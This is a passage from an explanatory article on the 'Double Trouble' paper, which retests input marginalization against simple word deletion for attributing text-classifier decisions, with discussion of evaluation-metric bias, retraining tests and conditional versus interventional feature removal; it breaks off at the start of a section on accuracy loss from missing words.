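# Anh Nguyen and the "Double Trouble" critique of explaining text classifiers with masked language models

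## From deleting words to replacing them with BERT, 2016 to 2020

*Double Trouble* (2022), by Thang Pham, Trung Bui, Long Mai and Anh Nguyen, is a paper about methods for explaining a text classifier's outputs. They retested input marginalization (IM), which scores a word's importance by using the language model BERT to replace it with other words. Across six metrics and three datasets, they found no evidence that IM beats simply deleting the word, and they argued that its earlier reported success came from a biased metric. Pham is the first author and Nguyen is the senior author. Much of Nguyen's other work is about whether explanations of neural networks can be trusted.

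A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for each label. They have millions of internal parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from these about why a particular review was labelled negative. One common remedy is to give each word of the input an attribution, a score for how much that word pushed the classifier towards or away from a label. Together the scores form an attribution map, which researchers usually display by colouring the words.

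### Leaving one word out

The most direct way to get such a score is to take a word away and run the classifier again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write this down for text. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the text x. The attribution of word i is then

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

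A positive score means the word supported the label, a negative score means it counted against the label, and a score near zero means deleting the word hardly changed the classifier's output. This method is called leave-one-out (LOO), and it requires one extra run of the classifier per word.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made word erasure a standard tool for language. They scored each word by how much erasing it lowered the log-likelihood of the correct label. In one of their sentiment networks, the words with the largest effect included "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful", as one would hope. Negative scores were useful for finding errors. In a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", erasing "bonehead" moved the network towards the correct, strongly positive label.

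There are several ways to run a model "without word i". LOO-empty deletes the word and closes the gap. LOO-zero replaces it with a padding token, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length, and LOO-unk replaces it with the token that stands for an unknown word. A token is the unit a model reads, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The same choice arises outside text. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 explanation methods into one framework, which describes each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarizes the effect. Researchers are still working on leave-one-out. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, look for ways to estimate the scores of all the tokens in a language model's prompt without a separate run for each.

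### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Attribution papers, including *Double Trouble*, use "counterfactual" for any altered copy of the input fed to the classifier to compute a score. A review with one word deleted is a counterfactual in this sense, whether or not the label changes.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the narrower idea of a "counterfactual explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For text, *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives the pair "I liked the movie" and "I hated the movie". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines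 the counterfactual for a text x as the solution to an optimization problem, namely the closest text to x that receives a different label.

A counterfactual explanation has to flip the label, and the user sees the edited text. Attribution methods use altered copies of the text only to compute scores, and the user sees only those scores. Li and colleagues worked on both kinds of explanation, since they also trained a system to find the fewest words whose removal changes a network's decision.

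### The complaint about unnatural text

In 2020 two groups objected that leave-one-out tests the classifier on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning text unlike the data it was trained on.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replace the second comma with a padding token, the probability drops to 0.890, even though the comma shouldn't affect the sentiment. They explain that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which would inflate the scores of unimportant words.

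Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, had made a similar complaint in April of that year. They imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative and correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting almost any word makes that sentence ungrammatical, so the label turns negative and the deleted word looks vital. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change the label, so no word seems to matter. In both cases the scores reflect how the classifier handles grammar and may have nothing to do with sentiment.

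The direction of the error is less certain than Kim and colleagues' example with a comma suggests. Feng and colleagues had already found networks that stay confident on nonsense. They removed the least important words one at a time from questions about a passage, and one network still answered correctly when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" had been reduced to "did". Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On inputs like that, removing a word would make it look less important than it is. The OOD complaint therefore shows that leave-one-out scores could be wrong in either direction. The size of the error when only one word is missing has to be measured, and an example with a comma is not enough to establish it.

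### How input marginalization works

Kim and colleagues proposed filling the gap with plausible words using a masked language model, which gives a probability to every word that could fill a blank. BERT is the best-known such model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and English Wikipedia by picking 15% of the tokens at random, replacing most of them with a special mask token, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT can also serve as a classifier after further training, so in this literature it is often both the model under study and the source of replacement words.

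To score one word, IM proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the word with the mask token and run BERT, which returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary of 30,522.
2. Drop every candidate with a probability of 10^-5 or less.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence in turn and run the classifier on the result.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by BERT's probability for the candidate.
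5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

Log-odds here means log2(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. Writing P(w) for BERT's probability of candidate w in the blank, and summing over the candidates that survive the cut-off, the two formulas are

m_i = Σ P(w) · f(x with w in place of word i) / Σ P(w)

a_i = log2[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log2[m_i / (1 − m_i)]

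The comma illustrates the effect of averaging. The fall from 0.979 to 0.890 gives the comma a score of about 2.5 on the log-odds scale. BERT's candidates to replace it include "a", which leaves the classifier's output at 0.977, and "not", which lowers it to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so "not" lowers the average output by about 0.001. If all the other candidates left the output unchanged, the comma's score would be roughly 0.07.

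Both the averaging and the log-odds go back to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008). In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted that work to images by filling patches with pixels sampled to suit their surroundings. They acknowledged that this gives less weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. IM likewise gives less weight to words that are easy to predict from the words around them.

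The cut-off in step 2 saves computation. It leaves 791 candidates per word on average, about 2.5% of the vocabulary, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. With a cut-off of 10^-3, only 33 candidates remain and the correlation is still 0.9928. Even so, at the recommended setting a sentence of 20 tokens needs nearly 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 20 for leave-one-out. A method that needs this much more computation ought to give clearly better scores.

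Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM, uses the same average over BERT's replacements, but it subtracts probabilities instead of log-odds and estimates the average from 100 sampled words per position. They applied it to the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly classified as negative. OLM gave "forced" a high score because many of the sampled replacements, such as "warm" and "beautiful", turned the prediction positive. The deletion and gradient methods they compared it with did not highlight the word.

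Over whole datasets, the correlation between OLM's scores and those from deletion was 0.60 on sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, 0.52 on film reviews, and 0.25 on sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The last figure is unsurprisingly low, because deleting a word can break a sentence's grammar, which is what the classifier judges in that task. The correlations show that the two methods disagree but not which is right, and Harbecke and Alt did not claim otherwise. They held that an explanation method should be justified by theory, and noted that the field had no general way of evaluating one.

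### The evidence for input marginalization

Kim and colleagues tried to show that their scores were better. Most of their tests used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, on which they trained three classifiers with accuracies between 73% and 86%. They compared IM with LOO-zero and, in one test, also with LOO-unk, both of which replace the missing word with a filler token. They did not compare it with LOO-empty, which simply deletes the word.

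Their main metric, AUC-rep, replaces the words of a sentence one at a time, from highest score to lowest, with words sampled from BERT, and records the classifier's probability for the original label. If the scores are good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20% of the tokens because BERT's predictions get worse when there are more gaps to fill. Over 700 sentences, the average area was 0.4972 for IM, about 6% smaller than for LOO-zero (0.5284) and 4% smaller than for LOO-unk (0.5170). The test also uses BERT to evaluate scores that BERT helped produce, a bias that Pham and colleagues later objected to.

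Two further comparisons used the sentiment tags that SST-2 provides for individual words, so they escape that objection:

- In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scored tokens included on average 72% of the words tagged positive under IM and 64% under LOO-zero. Ten is a generous allowance for short sentences. In one of 20 tokens, ten picked at random would catch half of the positive words.
- Across 500 explanations, words tagged neutral had a mean score of 0.053 under IM and 0.175 under LOO-zero. That is the right direction, though a method that shrank all its scores would also do well here, and IM gives near-zero scores to any word that BERT finds easy to predict.

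Both comparisons also measure plausibility, which is how well the scores agree with what people would mark as important. This is different from faithfulness, which is how well the scores reflect what the classifier relies on. A classifier that is wrong on a quarter of its reviews may well be relying on the wrong words.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For this task, Kim and colleagues used the SNLI dataset and a classifier with 63% accuracy. They showed coloured examples and reported that words in the second sentence of a pair scored about twice as high as words in the first, but they gave no scores comparing IM with any other method.

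One of Kim and colleagues' side experiments seems more troubling for IM than they thought. They gave BERT extra training on film reviews and then explained the same classifier again. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They saw this as progress, since neither word should indicate much about sentiment. But the classifier had not changed, so an IM score depends partly on the model that supplies the replacements.

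### A different argument about OOD inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accepted that OOD inputs are a problem but thought the usual argument for it too weak. They pointed out that, for one particular trained classifier, replacing a word is clearly what caused the drop in confidence. They objected instead that people expect attributions to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, whereas its output on inputs unlike that data depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting parameters. They called the resulting explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from the one people expect.

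Their solution, Counterfactual Training, changes the classifier and keeps the replacement simple. Each training batch also contains copies of its texts with at least half of the tokens removed at random and the labels unchanged, so that the classifier gets used to missing words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and it made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained classifier, which may rely on different words from the original.

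Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary classifiers' inputs, including averaging over a language model's replacements, as IM does. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how foreign the altered text was to the classifier. Although averaging over replacements is meant to keep inputs natural, accuracy with it was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best option, which was either the mask token or hiding the words from the network's attention mechanism. The test may overstate the problem for IM, though, because BERT has far less context when half the sentence is missing than when it fills a single blank.

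## The retest of input marginalization, 2021 to 2022

Pham and colleagues set out to learn whether IM's more natural inputs lead to better scores. Their paper first appeared online in October 2021, and Pham and colleagues published it in November 2022 at AACL-IJCNLP, a conference on computational linguistics. For each of three datasets, they added a classification layer to BERT and trained the whole network further:

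- SST-2, the film reviews that Kim and colleagues had used, with about 20 tokens per example. The classifier's accuracy was 92.66%.
- e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators also marked the words that justify each label. Examples have about 24 tokens and accuracy was 90.92%.
- MultiRC, in which the classifier reads a paragraph, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Examples have about 299 tokens and accuracy was 69.10%.

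They averaged over only BERT's ten most likely words for each position, where Kim and colleagues had averaged over 791. Those ten account for 81% to 92% of BERT's probability, depending on the dataset. Even with this shortcut, IM took 15 minutes on the SST sentences and 105 hours on MultiRC, while simple deletion took 3 minutes and 10.5 hours.

On SST-2, scores from the ten-word shortcut had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the original method, so individual words could score quite differently. The two versions did about equally well on the two tests where Pham and colleagues compared them, but strictly speaking, their other results apply only to the ten-word version.

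The most important addition was LOO-empty, the simple deletion that Kim and colleagues had left out of their comparisons.

### Tests that remove words the way a method does

The first two of the six tests, Deletion and Deletion-BERT, are variants of Kim and colleagues' AUC-rep. Deletion removes the top-scored words one by one instead of replacing them. Deletion-BERT replaces each word with BERT's most likely suggestion, whereas Kim and colleagues sampled one at random. Both tests stop after a fifth of the tokens, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

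| Dataset | Test (lower is better) | LOO-empty | LOO-unk | LOO-zero | IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.4464 | 0.4374 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2 | Deletion-BERT | 0.5065 | 0.5047 | 0.4970 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.2506 | 0.3742 | 0.2798 | 0.3912 |

On SST-2, IM was the worst of the four methods under Deletion and the best under Deletion-BERT, while LOO-empty went from best to worst. IM also came first under Deletion-BERT on e-SNLI, where its area under Deletion was more than 50% larger than LOO-empty's. Pham and colleagues concluded that each test favours the method that removes words the same way the test does, and that this had produced IM's apparent success.

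The first step supports them. LOO-empty gives its highest score to the word whose deletion lowers the classifier's output the most, and Deletion starts by deleting that word, so no other method can do better on that step for any classifier or sentence. Deleting a fifth of a 20-token review removes only four words, so the first step is a sizeable part of the test.

IM has the same advantage under Kim and colleagues' metric. IM ranks words by m_i, the classifier's average output over BERT's replacements. If the test also draws its replacements from BERT, m_i is the expected output after the first replacement (ignoring the cut-off for unlikely words). m_i matches that output less closely when the test always uses BERT's most likely word, which may be one reason IM's lead over LOO-zero was about 1% in the retest and 6% in the original.

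Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved a formal version of this. They considered two metrics based on removing single words. The first checks whether deleting the top-scored word flips the label, and the second measures how well the scores' ranking matches the drops in output when each word is deleted alone. Leave-one-out is optimal on both by construction, so a researcher who trusted either metric would have no reason to try another method.

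Pham and colleagues argued that three other common tests have the same bias "in principle", but they ran no experiments to check. Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's output falls when the top-scored words are removed, Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept, and Insertion adds words back in order of importance. The argument is easy to make for Comprehensiveness, which is nearly the same test as Deletion. It is weaker for Sufficiency and Insertion because they run the classifier on a few isolated words, while LOO-empty's scores come from texts with a single word missing.

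The advantage also shrinks as a test removes more words. Zhou and Shah computed Comprehensiveness on SST by deleting words one by one until none remained. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, compared with 0.218 for random scores (higher is better). Integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients and deletes nothing, did slightly better at 0.525. LIME, which removes many random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs, reached 0.682. Zhou and Shah illustrate what leave-one-out misses with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one adjective leaves two others to support the label, so none of them looks important.

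So a method has an advantage when the test removes words the same way it does, but it isn't guaranteed to win. That advantage can't fully explain why IM came last under Deletion, since LOO-zero and LOO-unk don't delete words and still beat it. The reversal does show that Kim and colleagues' main result depended on their choice of test.

### Retraining the classifier

Deletion is also open to the OOD complaint because it runs the classifier on shortened texts. ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to avoid this. The experimenter deletes the top-scored words from every example, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the more useful the deleted words must have been. ROAR-BERT replaces the words with BERT's suggestions instead of deleting them.

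Pham and colleagues ran both tests on SST-2, removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and training five classifiers each time. Accuracy with no words removed was 92.62%.

| Test | Words removed | LOO-empty | IM | Random words | p-value, LOO-empty against IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| ROAR | 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| ROAR | 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
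| ROAR-BERT | 10% | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| ROAR-BERT | 20% | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| ROAR-BERT | 30% | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

Both methods find words that matter. Removing the top 10% of words ranked by either method lowers the new classifier's accuracy by 15 to 18 points, compared with about 3 points for random words. The difference between the methods is small. LOO-empty is ahead in four of the six comparisons and IM in two, and only one difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.037). With six comparisons, the standard Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.008, so that difference would no longer be significant.

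With only five classifiers per condition, a true difference of about a point could easily go unnoticed. The results therefore rule out a large advantage for IM on this dataset, but they don't show that the methods are equally good. IM also gained nothing from ROAR-BERT, even though ROAR-BERT replaces words as IM does. Retraining may remove most of the bias that affects Deletion-BERT.

ROAR also has problems. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied removal tests for images and found that the shape of the removed area leaks information, regardless of what the pixels contained. Something similar could happen in text. The scores that decide which words to delete were computed for a particular label, so the pattern of missing words might help the new classifier predict that label.

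### Agreement with human highlights

The next test compares the scores with words that people marked as important. Pham and colleagues set negative scores to zero and counted a word as highlighted if its score exceeded a tuned threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of the words people marked that the method also highlighted, and F1 combines the two. For e-SNLI, they used words marked by at least two annotators and, separately, words marked by all three.

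| Human highlights | Method | Words highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (people: 37% of words) | IM | 30% | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.519 |
| | LOO-empty | 40% | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.534 |
| e-SNLI, two or more annotators (18%) | IM | 21% | 0.460 | 0.609 | 0.524 |
| | LOO-empty | 19% | 0.487 | 0.616 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI, all three annotators (9%) | IM | 14% | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
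| | LOO-empty | 10% | 0.469 | 0.588 | 0.521 |
| MultiRC (16%) | IM | 6% | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| | LOO-empty | 27% | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

LOO-empty has the higher F1 every time. Its e-SNLI result is the most convincing, because it highlights fewer words than IM and still catches more of the right ones. On SST, IM has higher precision, while LOO-empty has higher recall but highlights a third more words. When Kim and colleagues earlier compared methods using sentiment tags, they had each method highlight exactly ten words, and IM beat LOO-zero. Comparing IM and LOO-empty the same way would show how much of the SST result comes from the number of words highlighted.

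The gap looks largest on MultiRC, where LOO-empty's recall is 4.6 times IM's and its F1 is 2.5 times as high. (The paper's text gives the larger ratio for F1 and the smaller one for recall, but its own table shows the reverse.) Yet neither method does much better there than chance, so the dataset is weak evidence for either. LOO-empty highlights 27% of the words and catches 29% of the human highlights, when random highlighting would catch about 27%. IM highlights 6% of the words and catches 6.3%, when random highlighting would catch about 6%. The human highlights in MultiRC also cover whole sentences, which may be too coarse to test scores for single words.

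All of this measures plausibility. Pham and colleagues use it because they expect a classifier that predicts human labels well to rely on the words that people find indicative. That assumption is fair for a classifier with an accuracy above 90%, though such a classifier can still use shortcuts that no annotator would mark. The assumption is weak for the MultiRC classifier, which gets three answers in ten wrong.

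### Scrambling the classifier's last layer

Scores that explain a classifier should change when the classifier does. In the last test, Pham and colleagues randomized the classification layer's weights and recomputed the scores, using three classifiers each for SST-2 and e-SNLI. On SST-2, 62.27% of IM's scores changed sign, compared with 71.41% of LOO-empty's. On e-SNLI, the figures were 49.57% and 56.07%. IM's scores also changed less in size, by an average of 0.31 on SST-2 and 0.16 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for LOO-empty.

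They count a bigger change as better, which is reasonable as a rough guide, but it is hard to say how big the change should be. If positive and negative scores were equally common and the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, half of the signs would change, and three of the four percentages are already above that. IM's scores on SST are also smaller to begin with (0.17 on average, against 0.22), so they have less far to move. Only the last layer was random, so the rest of the network kept everything it had learned about the task.

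The test does support the narrower claim that IM scores depend less on the classifier than LOO-empty scores do. Pham and colleagues attribute this to words that BERT can easily guess, whose IM scores stay near zero regardless of the classifier.

### How strong the conclusions are

The abstract's main conclusion, that there is "no evidence" that IM is better than leave-one-out, is well supported. IM does better only under Deletion-BERT, which is biased towards it, and has no clear advantage in any of the four tests outside the Deletion family. IM also takes at least five times as much computation to run, so leave-one-out is the sensible default even if the two perform equally well.

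One figure caption in the paper goes further, describing IM's maps as "biased, less accurate, and less plausible" than LOO-empty's. IM does clearly worse under Deletion, a metric biased against it, and on e-SNLI's highlights, but hardly worse under ROAR. The evidence that its maps are "less accurate", in the sense of less faithful, is weak.

Pham and colleagues also understate the original evidence. They write that Kim and colleagues reported quantitative results for only one dataset and one metric. They are right that there was only one dataset, but Kim and colleagues also reported the two comparisons with sentiment tags, which the metric's bias doesn't account for. Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

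Pham and colleagues believed that they were the first to document the bias of the Deletion metric. They may have been the first to demonstrate it for IM, but the broader concern had already been raised. A month earlier, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had posted *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, which reviewed flaws in such evaluations and demonstrated each one with experiments. They urged researchers to stop pursuing better results on unreliable tests. Zhou and Shah cite both papers when they observe that some metrics favour some methods.

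### Later work on deletion metrics

Zhou and Shah reasoned from that observation that if a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, one might as well search directly for the scores that do best on it. They used beam search, which builds up a ranking word by word and keeps the most promising candidates, to maximize the difference between Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency. As expected, their explanations did best on that metric. They also did well on average on several other metrics and were competitive in tests where the right answer was known. So a method such as IM or LOO-empty may still be good even if it has an unfair advantage on a test that shares its logic.

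Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found that the tests themselves are fragile. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, they showed how to greatly raise a model's Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method exploits the fact that texts with words removed look unlike ordinary texts, which is the same problem that led to IM.

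Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested a gentler form of removal, which blanks out a random part of each word's internal vector in proportion to the word's score. They checked how often each metric ranked a real attribution map above a random one, counting ties against the metric. The usual form of Comprehensiveness did so in 39% of cases and the gentler form in 53%. For Sufficiency, the figures were 35% and 46%. Even the gentler forms are poor tests of a single explanation, although averages over many texts can still separate good methods from random scores.

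Comparing scores across classifiers raises a different problem, because the best attainable score varies from one classifier to another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two linear models of four features each, for which the correct attributions are known. Those attributions get a Comprehensiveness of 0.90 for the model that relies mostly on one feature and 0.75 for the model that relies on its features more evenly. In real networks, the best attainable score on the same reviews averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. They therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values attainable for that classifier and text.

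In Edin and colleagues' experiments with twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods, rescaling often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations. It mostly preserved the order of the methods within one classifier, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Pham and colleagues compared methods on the same classifier, so this problem has little effect on their Deletion results. However, rescaling does not correct the bias that Pham and colleagues described. Edin and colleagues used BERT-style mask tokens (or a substitute where a model had none) both to compute and to test leave-one-out scores.

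Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point to the same double use of removal in work on images, where the options range from filling a gap with an average value to painting in plausible content. The tests remain in use for large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models using Comprehensiveness, Sufficiency, infidelity and the rescaled curves of Edin and colleagues. It covers ReAgent, which scores a token by swapping in plausible alternatives, much as IM does. In such a comparison, the choice of replacement for a removed token can still favour one method over another.

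## Why replacing one word fails and replacing many may help, 2022 to 2026

IM's scores are no better than those from simple deletion, even though IM gives the classifier more natural text. Pham and colleagues trace this partly to IM's formula, which gives a near-zero score to any word that BERT can easily guess. They also found that deleting a single word does a classifier little harm, so replacing the word with BERT's guess can help only a little.

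### Words that BERT can guess

BERT's candidates for a gap include the word that originally stood there. Let p be the probability BERT gives to that word, f the classifier's output on the original text, and g its average output over all the other candidates. IM's average is then

m = p·f + (1 − p)·g

and the drop from the original output is

f − m = (1 − p)(f − g)

If BERT restores a missing word with probability p, any classifier's average output can fall by at most 1 − p, because its outputs lie between 0 and 1. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and the second contradicts it by describing people preparing cars for racing. BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the average output can fall by at most 0.0003. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times, the score of "hot" stayed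 near zero.

BERT often guesses the word it is meant to replace. Its top suggestion was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, with an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86 in those cases. On SST and e-SNLI, which contain short texts, BERT guessed the words that people highlighted less often (41% and 43%), so the problem affects important words less than the overall figures suggest. On MultiRC, it guessed highlighted words slightly more often (69%).

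Pham and colleagues conclude that a probability of 0.81 puts an "empirical upper-bound of 0.19" on a word's score. That bound holds for a difference in probabilities, but IM subtracts log-odds, which magnify small differences in probability near 1. The scores below are not in the paper but follow from IM's formula, assuming that g is 0.01, which means the other candidates almost always reverse the label.

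| Original output f | BERT's probability p for the original word | IM's average m | IM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.804 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.9897 | 0.04 |
| 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.8 |

A word with p = 0.81 can therefore still get about a third of the highest possible score. The raw IM scores in the paper's appendix include 6.2 for "solid" and 9.0 for "least", both far above 0.19. If the classifier were 99.96% confident, as it was in one of the paper's film reviews, even "hot" could reach 0.8, but a word that BERT never suggested could reach 17.9. The flaw is severe for words that BERT is nearly certain of and much weaker for the rest.

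Leaving the original word out of the average would keep p from affecting the result. Pham and colleagues reject this fix because the remaining candidates have almost no probability, and using them would create the unnatural text that IM is meant to avoid. They are right about "hot", whose next candidate, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001. The objection is weaker for a word with p = 0.81, because the other candidates share the remaining 0.19.

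### What it means to remove a word

A near-zero score for "hot" may be right. "Air balloons" contradicts "cars" about as clearly as "hot air balloons" does, so the classifier may not need the word. Whether such a score is right depends on what removing a feature should mean, which researchers had already debated for models that use tables of data. Conditional removal averages over the values that the other features make likely, as IM does, while interventional removal picks a value without regard to the other features.

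Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional removal. In their example, a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal in the data, and its output is simply the first input. They score the inputs with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. When both inputs are 1, interventional removal gives the second input a score of zero, while conditional removal gives it 1/4, half of the total credit, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

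IM removes only one word at a time, which leads to a different error in this example. If only the first input is missing, its value can be inferred from the second, so the conditional average equals the original output. The first input therefore scores zero, even though it is the only one the model uses. The second also scores zero, because the model does not use it. Interventional removal would give them 1/2 and 0.

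Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world, so one should measure an input's effect by breaking its link with the others. Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional Shapley values compute exactly that for linear models, so interventional removal was bound to perform best, apart from sampling error.

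Covert, Lundberg and Lee defend conditional removal in *Explaining by Removing*, arguing that it is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also show that, under certain conditions, the resulting scores measure how much information each feature carries. Zintgraf and colleagues, working with images, considered it an improvement that conditional removal gives predictable pixels less weight, since such pixels are redundant. In a picture of a saxophone, they found that replacing pixels without regard to their surroundings gave too much importance to easily predicted parts.

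Lundberg and Lee had also worked on an earlier paper that took neither side. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to learn, and they give an example for each side:

- An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. Using data from a lending site, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional scores.
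- A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares about the disease more than about any one model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores found more of the 40, because they spread credit among genes that vary together.

The second result depended on the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues trained a different linear model that spreads weight over related genes, interventional scores worked about as well as conditional ones. Training that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

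Kim and colleagues designed IM to explain what a classifier does, so it falls on the bank's side of this distinction. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI do too. By that standard, IM makes an error whenever the classifier relies on a word that BERT can guess. A user who sees a near-zero score can't tell whether the classifier ignores the word or BERT has put it back.

Under Janzing and colleagues' definition, IM's average is conditional, because BERT chooses candidate words based on the rest of the text. Pham and colleagues blur the distinction between conditional and interventional averages by writing IM's average in the notation of interventions and calling IM the closest estimate of a word's causal effect.

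However, interventional removal is hard to apply to text. Replacing "hot" with a random English word would usually produce nonsense, so the OOD objection would apply again. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two kinds of removal agree only when features are independent, which the words of a sentence never are. They treat replacing a feature with a fixed value as a special case of interventional removal. LOO-zero and LOO-unk do this, and LOO-empty comes close. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs.

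### The same effect in large language models

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies conditional removal to the prompt of a text-generating language model. A token's score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the model's response given the full prompt, and the denominator is the average probability of the same response over everything that could replace the token.

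The model being explained also supplies the weights for this average, so the method doesn't need BERT. The model predicts only the next token, but Bayes' rule turns these predictions into probabilities for the candidates that could fill a gap in the middle of a text. Each candidate's weight is proportional to its probability given the text before the gap, multiplied by the probability of the text after the gap once the candidate is in place. This removes one objection to IM, that its scores change when someone retrains the model that supplies the replacements.

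The method does not remove the effect of predictability. If the model gives the original token a probability p, the denominator is at least p times the numerator, so the score can't exceed log(1/p). In natural logarithms, the limit is 0.21 for p = 0.81 and 0.0003 for p = 0.9997. The limit is strict because the method compares probabilities rather than log-odds, so it restricts the scores of predictable tokens more than IM does.

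Shilpika and colleagues, who developed the method, regard these low scores as expected. They think a token that scores near zero in a reasonable prompt should be one that the rest of the prompt implies. They also report each token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what belongs in the gap. When a token scores near zero, low entropy indicates that it is predictable, while high entropy indicates that the context doesn't imply it and that it hardly affects the response. They found more of these high-entropy tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and took this as a sign of poor training.

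Reporting entropy would help users of IM too, because they could see which near-zero scores to distrust. They still couldn't tell whether the classifier relies on a predictable word. The evidence from language models is also thin, covering only seven prompts and eight models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters.

### One missing word does little damage

The other explanation for IM's poor results is that leave-one-out was less flawed than its critics thought. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy their classifiers lost on altered texts. They included LIME, which deletes about half of the words at a time.

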